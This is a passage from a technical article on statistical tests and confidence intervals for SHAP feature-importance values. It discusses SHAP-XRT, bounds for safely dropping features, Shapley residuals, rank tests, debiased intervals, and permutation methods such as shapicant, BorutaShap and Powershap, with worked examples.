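For large K, the bounds are close to 1 − γ and γ². The first follows because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. For the average difference to be γ, the prediction with feature j known must be the larger one in at least a fraction γ of draws, so the null statistic can equal or exceed it in at most a fraction 1 − γ.

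The SHAP value φ is a weighted average of these contributions over all sets C, so it has a bound as well. The null hypothesis is now that feature j makes no difference for any set C. Teneggi and colleagues average the p-values of the separate tests with the Shapley weights and double the result, which keeps the combined p-value valid even though the tests depend on each other. Then

expected combined p-value ≤ 2 (1 − φ K/(K + 1))

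These bounds are too loose for most SHAP values. In the smoking example, γ is 0.10, so the first bound is about 0.90, while the actual expected p-value was 0.26. The conditional SHAP value of smoking is 0.08, so the combined bound is about 1.84, which is uninformative because p-values can't exceed 1. A SHAP value has to be at least 0.975 to guarantee an expected p-value of 0.05, and many models can't produce one that large. If the average prediction is 50%, a feature that becomes known first can raise the prediction by at most 0.5, and that increase has a weight of 1/d in the SHAP value, where d is the number of features. With fewer than 20 features, the SHAP value therefore can't reach 0.975.

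A SHAP value close enough to 1 also limits the expected p-value for every set C, but this is guaranteed only above 0.917 for a model with four features and above 0.9992 for one with ten.

In the first of three experiments, Teneggi and colleagues used a known formula with six inputs and plotted p-values against contributions for 1,000 cases to illustrate the two bounds. In the second, they trained neural networks to detect a small cross in any of four patches of a noisy image. They estimated how often a contribution of at least 0.95 would flag a patch that contained a cross, for different amounts of training data and noise. Training data and noise matter because there is no reason to expect crosses to receive large contributions if the network hasn't learned to recognise them.

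The third experiment used 1,425 microscope images of human blood. A network learned to detect one type of infected cell with a validation accuracy above 99%. The features were the four quarters of each image. In one image, the only quarter with an infected cell had a SHAP value of about 1, and the p-values for all eight sets of other quarters were close to zero. In another image, two quarters contained infected cells, and each had a SHAP value of about 0.5. Either quarter is enough for a positive prediction, so each one matters only when the other is hidden, and the test rejected the null hypothesis for four of the eight sets. The model clearly responds to both quarters, but with a SHAP value of 0.5 the combined bound is about 1, which is uninformative.

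To hide a quarter of an image in this experiment, the researchers replaced it with its average over the training images, whereas the null hypothesis is defined using random draws given the visible quarters. They say popular SHAP software usually hides features by replacing them with their averages.

SHAP-XRT gives very large SHAP values a statistical meaning, but it doesn't supply a cut-off for a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values. Its bounds apply to a feature's signed SHAP value for one prediction, and none of its results cover an average of absolute values over many predictions.

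### Dropping features with small averages

If SHAP describes the model, a mean absolute SHAP value near zero should mean that the model barely uses the feature. Analysts rely on this when they delete the lowest-ranked features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the idea for marginal SHAP. They define a feature as safe to discard if any two possible rows that differ only in that feature get the same prediction.

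In one counterexample, the possible values of two features form a ring. The model's predictions on the ring depend on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point. This can happen because marginal SHAP also evaluates the model on artificial rows that lie off the ring, and the predictions there can cancel the effect.

In a smaller example that can be checked by hand, a made-up model predicts delivery times in hours from the van and the depot. Vans 1 and 2 work only from the north depot, and vans 3 and 4 only from the south. The predictions in brackets are for combinations that never occur.

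| | Van 1 | Van 2 | Van 3 | Van 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North depot | 4 | 6 | (8) | (2) |
| South depot | (8) | (2) | 4 | 6 |

The background data are the four real rows, so the average prediction is 5. For van 1, the average prediction is (4 + 8)/2 = 6 if we know only the van, (4 + 6 + 8 + 2)/4 = 5 if we know only the depot, and 4 if we know both. Learning the van first raises the prediction from 5 to 6, and learning it after the depot lowers the prediction from 5 to 4. These changes average to zero, so the van's SHAP value is zero. They also cancel for the other three vans.

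The depot's SHAP value is −1 for vans 1 and 3 and +1 for vans 2 and 4. The depot therefore has a mean absolute SHAP of 1 and the van has 0, although the van alone determines every real prediction. An analyst who used this ranking to drop a feature would wrongly remove the van.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues fix the method by averaging over what they call the extended distribution, in which each feature varies independently over its usual values. In the delivery example, the average then covers all eight combinations, including the four that never occur. The van's SHAP value is 2 or −2 for those four, so its mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 1.

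They prove that a model ignores a feature over the whole extended range if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere in that range. With two features, the proof takes a few lines. If the first feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere, then

f(x₁, x₂) = v(∅) + v({2}) − v({1})

for every combination of x₁ and x₂. Averaging both sides over x₂ turns the left side into v({1}), which therefore equals a constant minus itself and can't vary with x₁. The right side then depends only on x₂, and so does the model. The averaging step uses combinations that may never occur in the data, which is why zeros on the real rows are not enough.

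They also prove a version for averages that are small but not zero. Suppose a model with d features makes predictions between 0 and 1, and the mean absolute SHAP of one feature over the extended distribution is at most ε. Then some function that doesn't use that feature has an average squared difference from the model of less than d²ε. This bound is useful only when ε is very small, because a constant prediction of 0.5, which uses no features, already has a squared difference of at most 0.25 from any such model. To improve on that, ε must be below 0.0025 with ten features, or about 0.0003 with 30. The bound also averages over the extended distribution, where real combinations of feature values may be rare.

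The repair adds one step, which is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values on the shuffled table. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for KernelSHAP, a popular method that estimates SHAP values by regression. The guarantee has an extra error term because the number of rows is limited, but it holds even if KernelSHAP estimates the true SHAP values poorly.

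The guarantee works in one direction only. The depot's average is still 1 after the repair, so a large value doesn't show that the model needs the feature on real rows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their counterexamples deliberately, so the examples don't show how often ordinary trained models behave this way. They also say better methods exist for eliminating features, and they offer the repair to people who already use SHAP to do it. They call a deletion safe if it hardly changes the predictions, but such a deletion can still make the predictions less accurate, as with D in the four-feature model.

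### When contributions cancel

A feature can also get a SHAP value of zero without any impossible rows. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes a made-up admissions model with the score g + d − 2dg, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. The model admits applicants whose score is above zero. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the results are as follows.

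| Department | Applicant | Score | Decision | SHAP value of gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 2 | Admit | 0 |
| 1 | Not a man | 0 | Reject | 0 |
| −1 | Man | −4 | Reject | −2 |
| −1 | Not a man | 2 | Admit | 2 |

Gender decides every case in department 1, but its SHAP value there is always zero. For the rejected applicant in that department, the average score is 0 when nothing is known, 1 when only gender or only department is known, and 0 when both are known. Gender therefore adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, and SHAP averages the two to zero.

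The overall bar chart would still show the problem, because the mean absolute SHAP value of gender over all four kinds of applicant is 1, the same as for department. But an auditor could miss it when explaining single decisions or one department at a time. Averaging over department 1 alone, for example, would give a bar of zero for gender. Taking the background data from that department as well would fix this, by giving gender a SHAP value of 1 for men and −1 for everyone else.

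Kumar and colleagues found a similar cancellation in a model, trained on real data, that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For one combination of light level and hour, the predicted probability was 0.24 with neither known, 0.40 with only the light level known, 0.25 with only the hour known, and 0.01 with both known. The light level added 0.16 if it came first and subtracted 0.24 if it came second, which average to a SHAP value of only −0.04. Taking absolute values before averaging over rows doesn't help, because the cancellation happens when each SHAP value is calculated.

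The Shapley residual is a number proposed as a warning to accompany each SHAP value. It measures how far a feature is from adding the same amount regardless of which other features are known, and it is zero for a feature that does. At the point (1, 1, 1), the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ both give every feature a SHAP value of 1, if the features are independent with mean zero. All the residuals are zero in the first model, but x₂ and x₃ have non-zero residuals in the second because they interact. The calculation uses every subset of the features, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features.

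### Causes and outcomes

The SHAP documentation includes a warning by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They simulated 10,000 customers and trained a model to predict who would renew a subscription. The features with the longest SHAP bars were the customer's discount, advertising spending and number of reported bugs. Advertising had no effect on renewals in the simulation, but the model used it because it correlated with things that did, such as how much the customer used the product. When they tested the effect of advertising with a method that compares it with actual renewals after adjusting for the other features, the p-value was 0.85.

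They warn against mistaking correlations for causes, but they assume that the correlations are real. They write that the company can still use the model to forecast renewals as long as it predicts well on new data. But that condition applies to the model as a whole, and the four-feature model's error was only slightly higher with its two harmful features than without them.

Someone who ranks features by SHAP magnitude can accept all of this, because the ranking only describes how the model uses the features. Chen and colleagues, who favour marginal SHAP for loan decisions, say that a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response doesn't care about any particular model, since many different models may fit the data equally well. In their gene simulation, they improved the marginal SHAP ranking without changing the data or the true genes, by training a different kind of linear model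 that spreads its weight over correlated genes. A biologist who uses a SHAP bar chart to pick genes for the laboratory is assuming that those genes affect the drug response, and needs other evidence for that.

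## Confidence intervals and rank tests for SHAP magnitude

Some researchers accept the mean absolute SHAP value as the measure of importance and try to put a confidence interval around it. The value can vary by chance for several reasons. Most SHAP software samples feature sets, so a second run on the same model gives slightly different values. The average also depends on which rows the analyst explains, and the model itself depends on which rows it was trained on. Existing methods differ mainly in which of these sources of variation they cover, and an interval that leaves out variation from the training data can be far too narrow.

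### Error from sampling feature sets

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) tests whether the top ranks would stay the same with unlimited sampling. The simplest sampling method draws n random sets of features and averages the changes in the prediction when feature j is added to each set. This average is unbiased. With many draws it is also roughly normal, and its variance is the variance of the individual changes divided by n, which gives each SHAP value a standard error.

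Suppose the three largest SHAP values for one prediction are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.03. The gap between the top two is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.042, and an ordinary one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.03. This p-value is too small because we decided which feature to call the largest after seeing the estimates. Goldwasser and Hooker correct for this by looking only at runs in which this feature comes first, and computing how often a gap at least this large would appear among them if the feature's true value were no larger than its rival's. Here the runner-up is the closest rival, so the corrected p-value is twice the ordinary one, or 0.06, which verifies the top rank at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

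The analyst repeats the test against every lower-ranked feature and keeps the largest p-value. To check an existing ranking, the analyst tests first place against everything below it, then second place, and so on until a test fails. If α is the allowed error rate, the verified ranks are all correct with probability at least 1 − α. Another version checks which features belong in the top K, ignoring their order, and the analyst must choose K beforehand.

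Goldwasser and Hooker tried this on neural networks for five public datasets with 12 to 30 features. They picked 30 cases from each dataset, computed each case's SHAP values 50 times, and treated the most common ranking as the true one. Even for the worst case in any dataset, at most 4% of runs verified a false ranking when they allowed 5%, and at most 12% did when they allowed 20%. But the check often verified very little. On the German credit data, at the 5% level, it could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases.

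### Sampling until the ranking is stable

Goldwasser and Hooker also offer two algorithms that keep sampling until they can verify the top K features. Retesting after every batch of samples is risky with ordinary p-values because each test is another chance for a false positive.

SPRT-SHAP deals with this by using the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each batch, it divides the likelihood of the draws if the observed order is right by their likelihood if it is wrong. It stops when this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, where β is the tolerated rate of missed findings. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the threshold is 8.

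StableSHAP uses ordinary p-values, but when it can't separate two features it throws away their draws and starts those two again with a larger sample. The new number of draws per feature is

n′ = (z / gap)² × (s₁² + s₂²)

where z is 1.96 for α = 0.05, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the single jumps. If the estimates in the example above came from 1,000 draws each, both variances are 0.9 and n′ is about 1,080. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a margin of around 10%. The other features keep their draws, so the computing effort goes to the contested ranks. For one person in a census dataset, StableSHAP spent only the initial 100 draws on marital status, which led by a wide margin.

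The argument for StableSHAP seems weaker than the one for SPRT-SHAP. Fresh draws make each new test independent of the last, but the chance of at least one error still grows with the number of tests. Two independent tests with a 10% error rate have a 19% chance of at least one error. In the experiments, StableSHAP's worst error rates equaled the limits of 10% and 20%, while SPRT-SHAP's never exceeded 8%. However, SPRT-SHAP was so conservative that it could not verify the full order of the top five features in nine of ten combinations of dataset and error limit.

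They also adapted the approach to LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's predictions at random points near the case. The version they tested picks features one at a time and generates new data at each step, so they divided α by the number of features to pick. The worst error rate was 8% on the credit data and 2% on the other four datasets. On two datasets, the method could not verify a full top five.

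### Absolute values and sampling noise

Goldwasser and Hooker let users rank features by absolute value, on the assumption that the scores are independent, normal and unbiased, with known variances. This is mostly harmless for one prediction, since a SHAP value many standard errors from zero stays roughly normal when we drop its sign. The assumption fails close to zero. If the true SHAP value is 0 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the estimate's absolute value averages 0.04 rather than 0.

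In a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP, this error affects the value from every row. A feature that the model ignores would then have a mean absolute SHAP of 0.04 no matter how many rows the analyst explains, and only more draws per row would reduce it. Exact methods, such as the fast one for trees, avoid the problem. Goldwasser and Hooker's theory covers mean absolute SHAP, with the explained rows as the random draws, but their experiments are all on single predictions.

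More computation also can't show whether a feature carries signal. In the four-feature linear model, each feature changes the prediction by the same amount whichever other features are known, so sampling feature sets adds no error. The noise feature B ranks above D every time, and a rank test that covers only this sampling error would correctly verify that order.

### Variation between explained rows

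Most published SHAP rankings come with no statistical test. Kim, Lee and Seo (2024), in *CLE-SH*, searched the medical database PubMed for papers from the first week of April 2024 that mentioned both SHAP and machine learning. They found 38 and could read 33, of which about 85% included a summary plot of SHAP values. Among the papers that showed only some of their features, 15% had used a feature selection method, and most of the others showed a round number such as 10, 15 or 20 without giving a reason. Only one paper applied statistics to its SHAP values, and it did not do so to validate them. One week in one field is a small sample, but the habit is probably familiar to readers of such papers.

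Their software package, also called CLE-SH, chooses the number of features with tests between neighbours in the ranking. It works as follows:

1. Rank the features by mean absolute SHAP.
2. Compare the absolute SHAP values of each feature with those of the next one down. If both sets look normal, use a paired t-test, which compares averages row by row. Otherwise use the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether values from one set tend to be larger than values from the other.
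3. Mark a possible cut wherever the p-value is below 0.05.
4. Among the possible cuts between 10 and 20 features, choose the one with the largest gap to the next cut.

Users can change the default limits of 10 and 20. With these defaults, the package selects from the same range of round numbers that the survey criticises.

Absolute SHAP values are usually skewed, so the package will mostly use the rank-sum test, which doesn't compare averages. The rare yes-or-no flag and the normal feature from the earlier example both had a mean absolute SHAP of about 0.20, but the normal feature has the larger absolute value in about 68% of comparisons between rows. With a thousand rows, the difference would be highly significant under this test even though the means are almost equal. The test also treats the two sets of values as independent samples, although they come from the same rows.

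The larger problem is that these tests don't use the outcome. Kim and colleagues' package takes only the feature table, the SHAP values, and the outcome's name, which it uses only in the wording of its report. In the four-feature example, with 100 explained rows, a typical p-value is about 0.03 for C against B and 0.002 for B against D. So the package would place a significant cut between a noise feature and the real feature ranked below it, which is correct as a finding about the model.

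Kim and colleagues recommend the package for early exploration, not as the last step of an analysis. But a reader who sees "statistically significant" next to a biomarker will probably take it as a statement about the disease.

### Intervals for a fixed model

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) handles the statistics more carefully, but its score still describes the model. The score is each feature's Shapley share of the variance of the model's predictions, computed with the conditional value function. In a linear model with independent standard normal features, that share is the feature's squared slope.

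Like the absolute value, the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average. Gnasso corrects this for squares by splitting the random draws into two halves, computing the deviation from the model's prediction separately with each half, and multiplying the two results. The sampling noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average.

In simulations with 500 rows and five independent features, 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of 100 repetitions. This held even for the two features the model did not use. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, their intervals contained the true value only 73% and 68% of the time.

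The method compares the model's predictions with other predictions from the same model, so again it doesn't use the outcome once the model is trained. With 500 rows, B's share of 0.09 would be about six standard errors above zero. Gnasso also applied the method to models of concrete strength and Californian house prices, and all eight features in each were significant after a correction for multiple tests. Given enough rows, we should expect this for almost any feature a model uses, although it is plausible for concrete, where each feature is an ingredient or the age of the mix.

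### Correlating a feature with its own SHAP values

Another kind of test concerns the direction of a feature's effect on the prediction instead of its size. Sadowski, Lalk and colleagues (2025), in *Negative and Positive Body‐Related Emotions Derived From Voice Recordings*, recorded 132 women, 60 of them with anorexia or bulimia, as they described their bodies in front of a mirror. A language model scored the transcripts for 27 emotions, and a second model predicted the severity of each woman's eating disorder symptoms from those scores. The researchers divided the women into ten groups and predicted symptom severity in each group with a model trained on the other nine. Within each group, they correlated every feature with its SHAP values, then computed a p-value for each feature from its ten correlations.

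For a linear model, this correlation is uninformative because it is exactly 1 or −1 for any feature with a nonzero slope, including noise features. Only its sign, which matches the slope's, can vary between the ten groups. Any two of the ten models share eight ninths of their training rows, so a slope that arose by chance usually keeps its sign. With an ordinary linear regression on independent features, a noise feature's slope has the same sign in all ten models about 60% of the time. Its ten correlations are then identical, and any test based on their spread will give a highly significant result.

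Sadowski and colleagues let the software choose between six algorithms, including some that set weak slopes to zero, so the false positive rate in their analysis is hard to guess. They report that disgust predicted more severe symptoms, with a p-value below 0.001. This finding has better support from a direct comparison in the same paper, in which women with anorexia or bulimia expressed disgust more often than healthy women.

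### Intervals for the true relation

None of these methods accounts for the error in the model itself. Joseph captures this error by retraining the model many times on resampled rows. Whitehouse and colleagues derive it mathematically for both mean absolute and mean squared SHAP.

The first step is to replace the trained model with the true average outcome for people (or houses, or days) with given feature values. This function is unknown, but it has marginal SHAP values, and each feature's mean absolute SHAP value is a fixed number that we can estimate from data. In the four-feature example, this number is 0.80 times the true slope, or 0.80 for A, 0 for B, 0.08 for C and 0.16 for D. Magnitude measured on the true function therefore ranks the features correctly here, as A, D, C, B.

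The obvious estimate is to train a model and average its SHAP values as usual. The trouble is that the model's errors go straight into the average. Mean squared SHAP shows this most easily, because for a standard normal feature in a linear model it is the squared slope. If the true slope is θ and the fitted one is β, the error in the estimate is

β² − θ² = 2θ(β − θ) + (β − θ)²

The first part is proportional to the error in the slope. The errors of flexible machine-learning models shrink more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the number of rows. An ordinary confidence interval shrinks at the rate 1/√n, so as the data grow, it narrows around a wrong value.

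Whitehouse and colleagues remove the first part with two correction terms. They take pairs of rows that played no part in training, one to explain (x) and one as background (x′, with outcome y′), and average this quantity over all pairs:

φ(x)² + γ(x) × (ψ(x, x′) − φ(x)) + α(x′) × (y′ − μ(x′))

Here μ is the trained model, φ is an estimate of the SHAP value at each point, and ψ is the SHAP value computed from μ with x′ as the only background row. The weight γ is the slope of the score, which is 2φ(x) when the score is φ(x)². The middle term corrects φ if it doesn't match the SHAP values of μ. The last term corrects errors in μ and is the only term that uses the outcome. It measures whether the model's errors on new rows are related to the feature, with a weight α that depends on γ and on how common each artificial row is among real ones.

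In the linear example, φ and μ match, so the middle term averages zero. The weight α is 2β times the feature, and the last term averages 2β(θ − β). The whole estimate is then θ² − (θ − β)², which is also the formula for the change in squared error from replacing the feature with its mean.

| Feature | True mean squared SHAP | Uncorrected estimate | Corrected estimate (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
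| A | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The corrected estimates put the features in the right order. For A, the error falls from 0.19 to 0.01. For B it stays the same size and only changes sign, because the remaining error is the square of the slope's error, and a slope that is off by 0.3 leaves 0.09. This part shrinks quickly as the model improves: a slope error ten times smaller leaves a hundredth of it. The theory therefore accepts models whose errors shrink only a little faster than the fourth root of n grows, along with similar conditions on the weights. (SPVIM, a related score based on predictive accuracy, doesn't need these corrections.)

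### Smoothing the absolute value

Confidence intervals are harder to construct for mean absolute SHAP, the score in most bar charts. The weight γ equals the slope of the absolute value, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so a tiny error in a SHAP value near zero can flip the sign of the correction. Assuming that no SHAP values fall near zero is unrealistic, since a feature may be irrelevant for part of the population.

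Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ| × tanh(b|φ|). The tanh factor rises from 0 towards 1 as |φ| grows, and b controls how sharply it rises. With b = 10, a SHAP value of 0.5 becomes 0.49995, 0.1 becomes 0.076, 0.01 becomes 0.001, and 0 stays 0.

If b is too small, the smoothed score stays below the real one, and if it is too large, the smoothing no longer removes the kink. In the simple case where SHAP values don't pile up near zero, b has to grow faster than the fourth root of n but slower than its square root. For 10,000 rows that suggests a value between 10 and 100, though the theory only specifies how fast b should grow, not its exact value. Smoothing also requires more accurate SHAP estimates, with errors that shrink faster than n to the power −3/8 instead of −1/4.

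If all this works, the intervals are much wider than those that reflect only variation between rows. In the four-feature example with 1,000 rows, the variance formula of Whitehouse and colleagues gives D a standard error of about 0.063. The variation of D's absolute SHAP values between rows gives 0.004, about 17 times less, because it leaves out the noise in the outcome. With estimates centred on the true values, the 95% intervals would be 0.67 to 0.93 for A, 0.04 to 0.28 for D and −0.04 to 0.20 for C, so even 1,000 rows would not be enough to distinguish C from zero.

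Whitehouse and colleagues don't test whether their 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. Their simulations cover a related task, learning one feature's SHAP value as a function of all the features. They used five correlated features, neural networks and between 500 and 20,000 rows, with six repetitions. The mean squared error of a corrected method that used all the rows for both training steps fell from 0.68 with 500 rows to 0.14 with 20,000. The error of an uncorrected method that split the rows between the steps fell from 1.75 to 0.29. These figures combine the effect of the correction with that of using more rows in each step, although Whitehouse and colleagues report that the correction consistently helped. The theory assumes separate data for the two steps, but the better result came from using the same data for both.

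### Features with exactly zero importance

The intervals are least reliable under the null hypothesis that most users want to test. If a feature has no effect on the outcome, its true SHAP value is zero everywhere, and so are the weights γ and α, which makes every term in the variance formula zero. The estimate then approaches zero faster than 1/√n, the estimated standard error also goes to zero, and the normal distribution no longer describes their ratio.

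In ordinary regression, for example, suppose we estimate mean squared SHAP with the squared slope, and let z be the slope divided by its standard error. The standard approximation gives the squared slope a standard error of twice the slope times the slope's standard error, so the squared slope divided by its standard error is z/2. A 5% test on the squared slope therefore rejects only when z is beyond ±3.92, instead of ±1.96. This happens for about 1 noise feature in 11,000, rather than the intended 1 in 20. The test is valid but has very little power, and it misses a feature with z = 3, which an ordinary regression would detect easily. Other estimators may have the opposite problem and reject too often for noise features.

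Whitehouse and colleagues suggest replacing the estimated variance with a positive constant c whenever it falls below c. For a feature with zero importance, the interval then narrows more slowly than the importance estimate approaches zero, so with enough data it almost always contains zero. The interval is wider than necessary for a feature whose true variance lies between zero and c.

This corrects coverage in the limit, but it doesn't provide a test with a 5% false positive rate, because the rate for noise features goes to zero. It also doesn't determine c. With 1,000 rows, a floor of 0.01 gives a noise feature an interval of at least ±0.006, and a floor of 4 gives at least ±0.12. Both floors are valid in theory, but at a realistic sample size the narrower interval could easily exclude zero.

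### A bootstrap test of zero importance

*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke, 2026) avoids the problem by testing the SHAP values themselves, not their average size. It studies medical treatments that help some patients more than others. It applies the Shapley formula to a conditional value function, the average treatment effect among people who share the known features. The null hypothesis is that a feature's Shapley value is zero for everyone.

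The usual theory fails at zero because an average magnitude can't be negative, which puts zero at the edge of its possible values. The Shapley value as a function of the features can be positive or negative at any point, so its estimate can fall on either side of zero. In the regression example, this is like using the slope instead of its square.

Data can't pin down a whole function at the rate 1/√n, so they smooth it first. Each person's Shapley value becomes a weighted sum over the population, in which people with similar features count more. With suitable weights, such as a bell curve, the smoothed function is zero everywhere only if the original is. The test then has four steps:

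1. Fit models for the outcome and for who receives the treatment.
2. Estimate the smoothed function, with a correction for errors in those models.
3. Compute a single number for the overall size of the function.
4. Resample the rows thousands of times to find out how large this number gets from sampling error alone, and reject the null hypothesis if the observed number is above the 95th percentile.

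In simulations with 250 to 2,000 rows, the test controlled the false positive rate. Its power was low in small samples and improved considerably in larger ones. Averaging over 40 random orders of the features worked about as well as the exact Shapley formula, which was already too slow with ten features.

Morzywołek and colleagues applied the test to 597 previously infected people in a Covid-19 vaccine trial. They found evidence that two of six characteristics, country and antibody level before vaccination, changed the vaccine's effect on later antibody levels. People who started with fewer antibodies gained more, which the researchers attribute partly to a limit on how many antibodies the body can make.

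Whitehouse and colleagues object that conclusions about a simplified version of the SHAP function may not hold for the true one. This objection is fair for the confidence intervals in the vaccine study, which describe the size of the smoothed function. It is weaker against the test, because smoothing with suitable weights can't turn a non-zero function into zero.

Morzywołek and colleagues say the same method extends to ordinary prediction if the average outcome replaces the treatment effect. In the four-feature example, the null hypothesis would then be true for B and false for A, C and D, whatever slopes the analyst's model learned.

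## Comparing SHAP values with those of noise features and shuffled outcomes

Intervals that account for errors in the model rely on a lot of theory. A simpler way to judge a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is to compare it with the values that noise produces under the same training procedure. Analysts either add random features to the data or shuffle the outcomes, which removes any real relation between the features and the outcomes. They then retrain the model, usually many times.

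### Does the model predict anything?

The model as a whole should be tested first, because even a model that predicts no better than chance produces a SHAP ranking. The check has four steps:

1. Train the model and measure how well it predicts held-out rows.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the rows and leave the features as they are.
3. Repeat the entire training procedure on the shuffled data, including any tuning and feature selection, and measure performance again.
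4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 n times. Count the shuffles, r, in which the model did at least as well as the real one.

The p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of shuffles and r is the number that do at least as well as the real data. The null hypothesis is that the outcome is unrelated to the features taken together. If so, the real order of the outcomes is another random order, and the real model is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 results. The simpler fraction r/n is slightly too small, and is zero when no shuffle does as well as the real data.

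Step 3 includes feature selection because choosing features can also cause overfitting. *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2010) cites earlier work in which selection led to a classifier that used only uninformative features and was still 100% accurate on its training rows.

*What makes a scent trigger a memory?* (Greco-Vuilloud, Ruby and colleagues, 2025) shows how the shuffling test can go wrong. The researchers predicted whether 106 people would recognise odours they had smelled a few days earlier. They used SHAP values from the training rows to choose features, then ran the shuffling test on the same rows. They describe retraining the model after each shuffle, but not repeating the feature selection. They also report a p-value of 0.001 from 100 shuffles, but the smallest possible value is 1/101, or 0.0099, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint.

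On held-out trials, the model correctly classified 72% of recognised odours (111 of 155) and 40% of missed ones (17 of 43). The average of the two rates is 56%, which is only about 1.3 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing because there were so few missed odours. For a second prediction task, Greco-Vuilloud and colleagues interpreted a random forest instead of a slightly more accurate model because the forest's SHAP values were larger and more evenly spread. Larger SHAP values do not indicate a better model, although separate regressions did support most of the study's conclusions.

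### Testing single features with shuffled outcomes

The software package shapicant tests each feature by shuffling the outcomes. It computes SHAP values for the real model and for a model retrained after each shuffle, then applies the same p-value formula to each feature. It averages a feature's positive and negative SHAP values separately, and the feature has to exceed its shuffled scores on both averages. According to shapicant's *API Reference*, the default is 100 shuffles, so the model has to be trained 101 times.

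We can apply a simplified version to the four-feature linear model, using ordinary mean absolute SHAP values. With 50 rows of shuffled outcomes, the fitted slopes vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.34. A typical set of 100 shuffles would give these results:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Shuffles that reach it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 1 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.24 | 38 | 0.39 |
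| C | 0.32 | 24 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.16 | 56 | 0.56 |

Only A is significant, so the noise feature B no longer appears to have an effect. D has a real effect, but 50 rows are too few to detect it. All four features get the same range of scores from shuffled outcomes, so a longer bar always means a smaller p-value. In this kind of model, the comparison therefore adds a cut-off to the bar chart but can't correct its ranking.

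With 50 features, 100 shuffles are no longer enough. If all 50 are noise and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at a cut-off of 0.05 is about 92%. The Bonferroni correction lowers this chance by dividing the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/50 = 0.001. But 100 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.0099, so no feature could pass, however strong its effect. The analyst would need at least 999 shuffles.

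A less strict option is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the selected features. With 100 shuffles, it would select either nothing or at least ten of the 50 features, because the smallest possible p-value, 0.0099, is too large for a shorter list to pass. Alternatively, each feature can be compared with the highest score that any feature gets in each shuffle. This accounts for the 50 comparisons, so a p-value of 0.0099 is small enough. However, features that tend to score high by chance raise the threshold for all the others.

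Shapicant selects every feature whose p-value is at or below the user's cut-off, so the correction is up to the user.

### Shuffled copies of every feature

*BorutaShap* (Keany, 2020) keeps the outcomes as they are and adds noise features. It adapts Boruta, the older method of Kursa and Rudnicki, and works only with tree-based models. The steps are as follows:

1. Add a shuffled copy of every feature, called a shadow feature.
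2. Train the model on the real and shadow features together, and compute SHAP scores for all of them.
3. Record a hit for each real feature that scores higher than the best shadow feature.
4. Repeat with new shuffles. Confirm features with significantly many hits, drop those with significantly few, and continue with the rest.

Train in Data's *Is Boruta dead?* describes step 4 as a test of whether a feature beats the best shadow (a "hit") in more than half of the rounds. The null hypothesis is therefore that the chance of a hit is 50%. With 50 features and a Bonferroni correction, a feature needs at least 18 hits in 20 rounds, or 10 in 10. The example in Ecosyste.ms' *Boruta-Shap*, a copy of the software's documentation, allows up to 100 rounds, each with up to twice the original number of features. The software can compute SHAP values for only a sample of the rows, which reportedly cuts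 the running time by up to 80%.

Kursa and Rudnicki tested the original Boruta on Madelon, an artificial dataset with 2,000 rows, 20 relevant features and 480 noise features. It confirmed all 20 relevant features and none of the noise features after running 51 random forests in 1.86 hours. But the original method scores features by permutation importance, which uses the outcomes directly, while BorutaShap scores them by SHAP magnitude, which does not.

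### One random feature, added repeatedly

Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022), in *Powershap*, reduce the cost by adding only one noise feature, which works as follows:

1. Add a feature with random values between −1 and 1.
2. Train the model on 80% of the rows and compute every feature's mean absolute SHAP on the other 20%.
3. Repeat with a new random feature and a new split of the rows.
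4. Average the random feature's score over all rounds. A real feature's p-value is the share of rounds in which it scored below that average.

The implied null hypothesis is that the feature affects predictions no more than a random feature does. Verhaeghe and colleagues acknowledge that their p-value, r/n, is too small. With ten rounds, the corrected formula can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. They keep r/n because their default cut-off of 0.01 would otherwise require 100 rounds. In practice, a feature passes if it scores above the random feature's average in every round.

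Powershap chooses the number of rounds with a power calculation. After ten rounds, it takes the gap between the average scores of a feature and the random feature, and divides it by a pooled standard deviation. It then works out how many rounds a t-test would need to detect a gap of that size 99% of the time at the 0.01 level. The first ten rounds are enough for a gap of two standard deviations, which needs about nine. A gap of one standard deviation needs about 25, so Powershap runs the extra rounds in batches of at most ten and recalculates after each batch.

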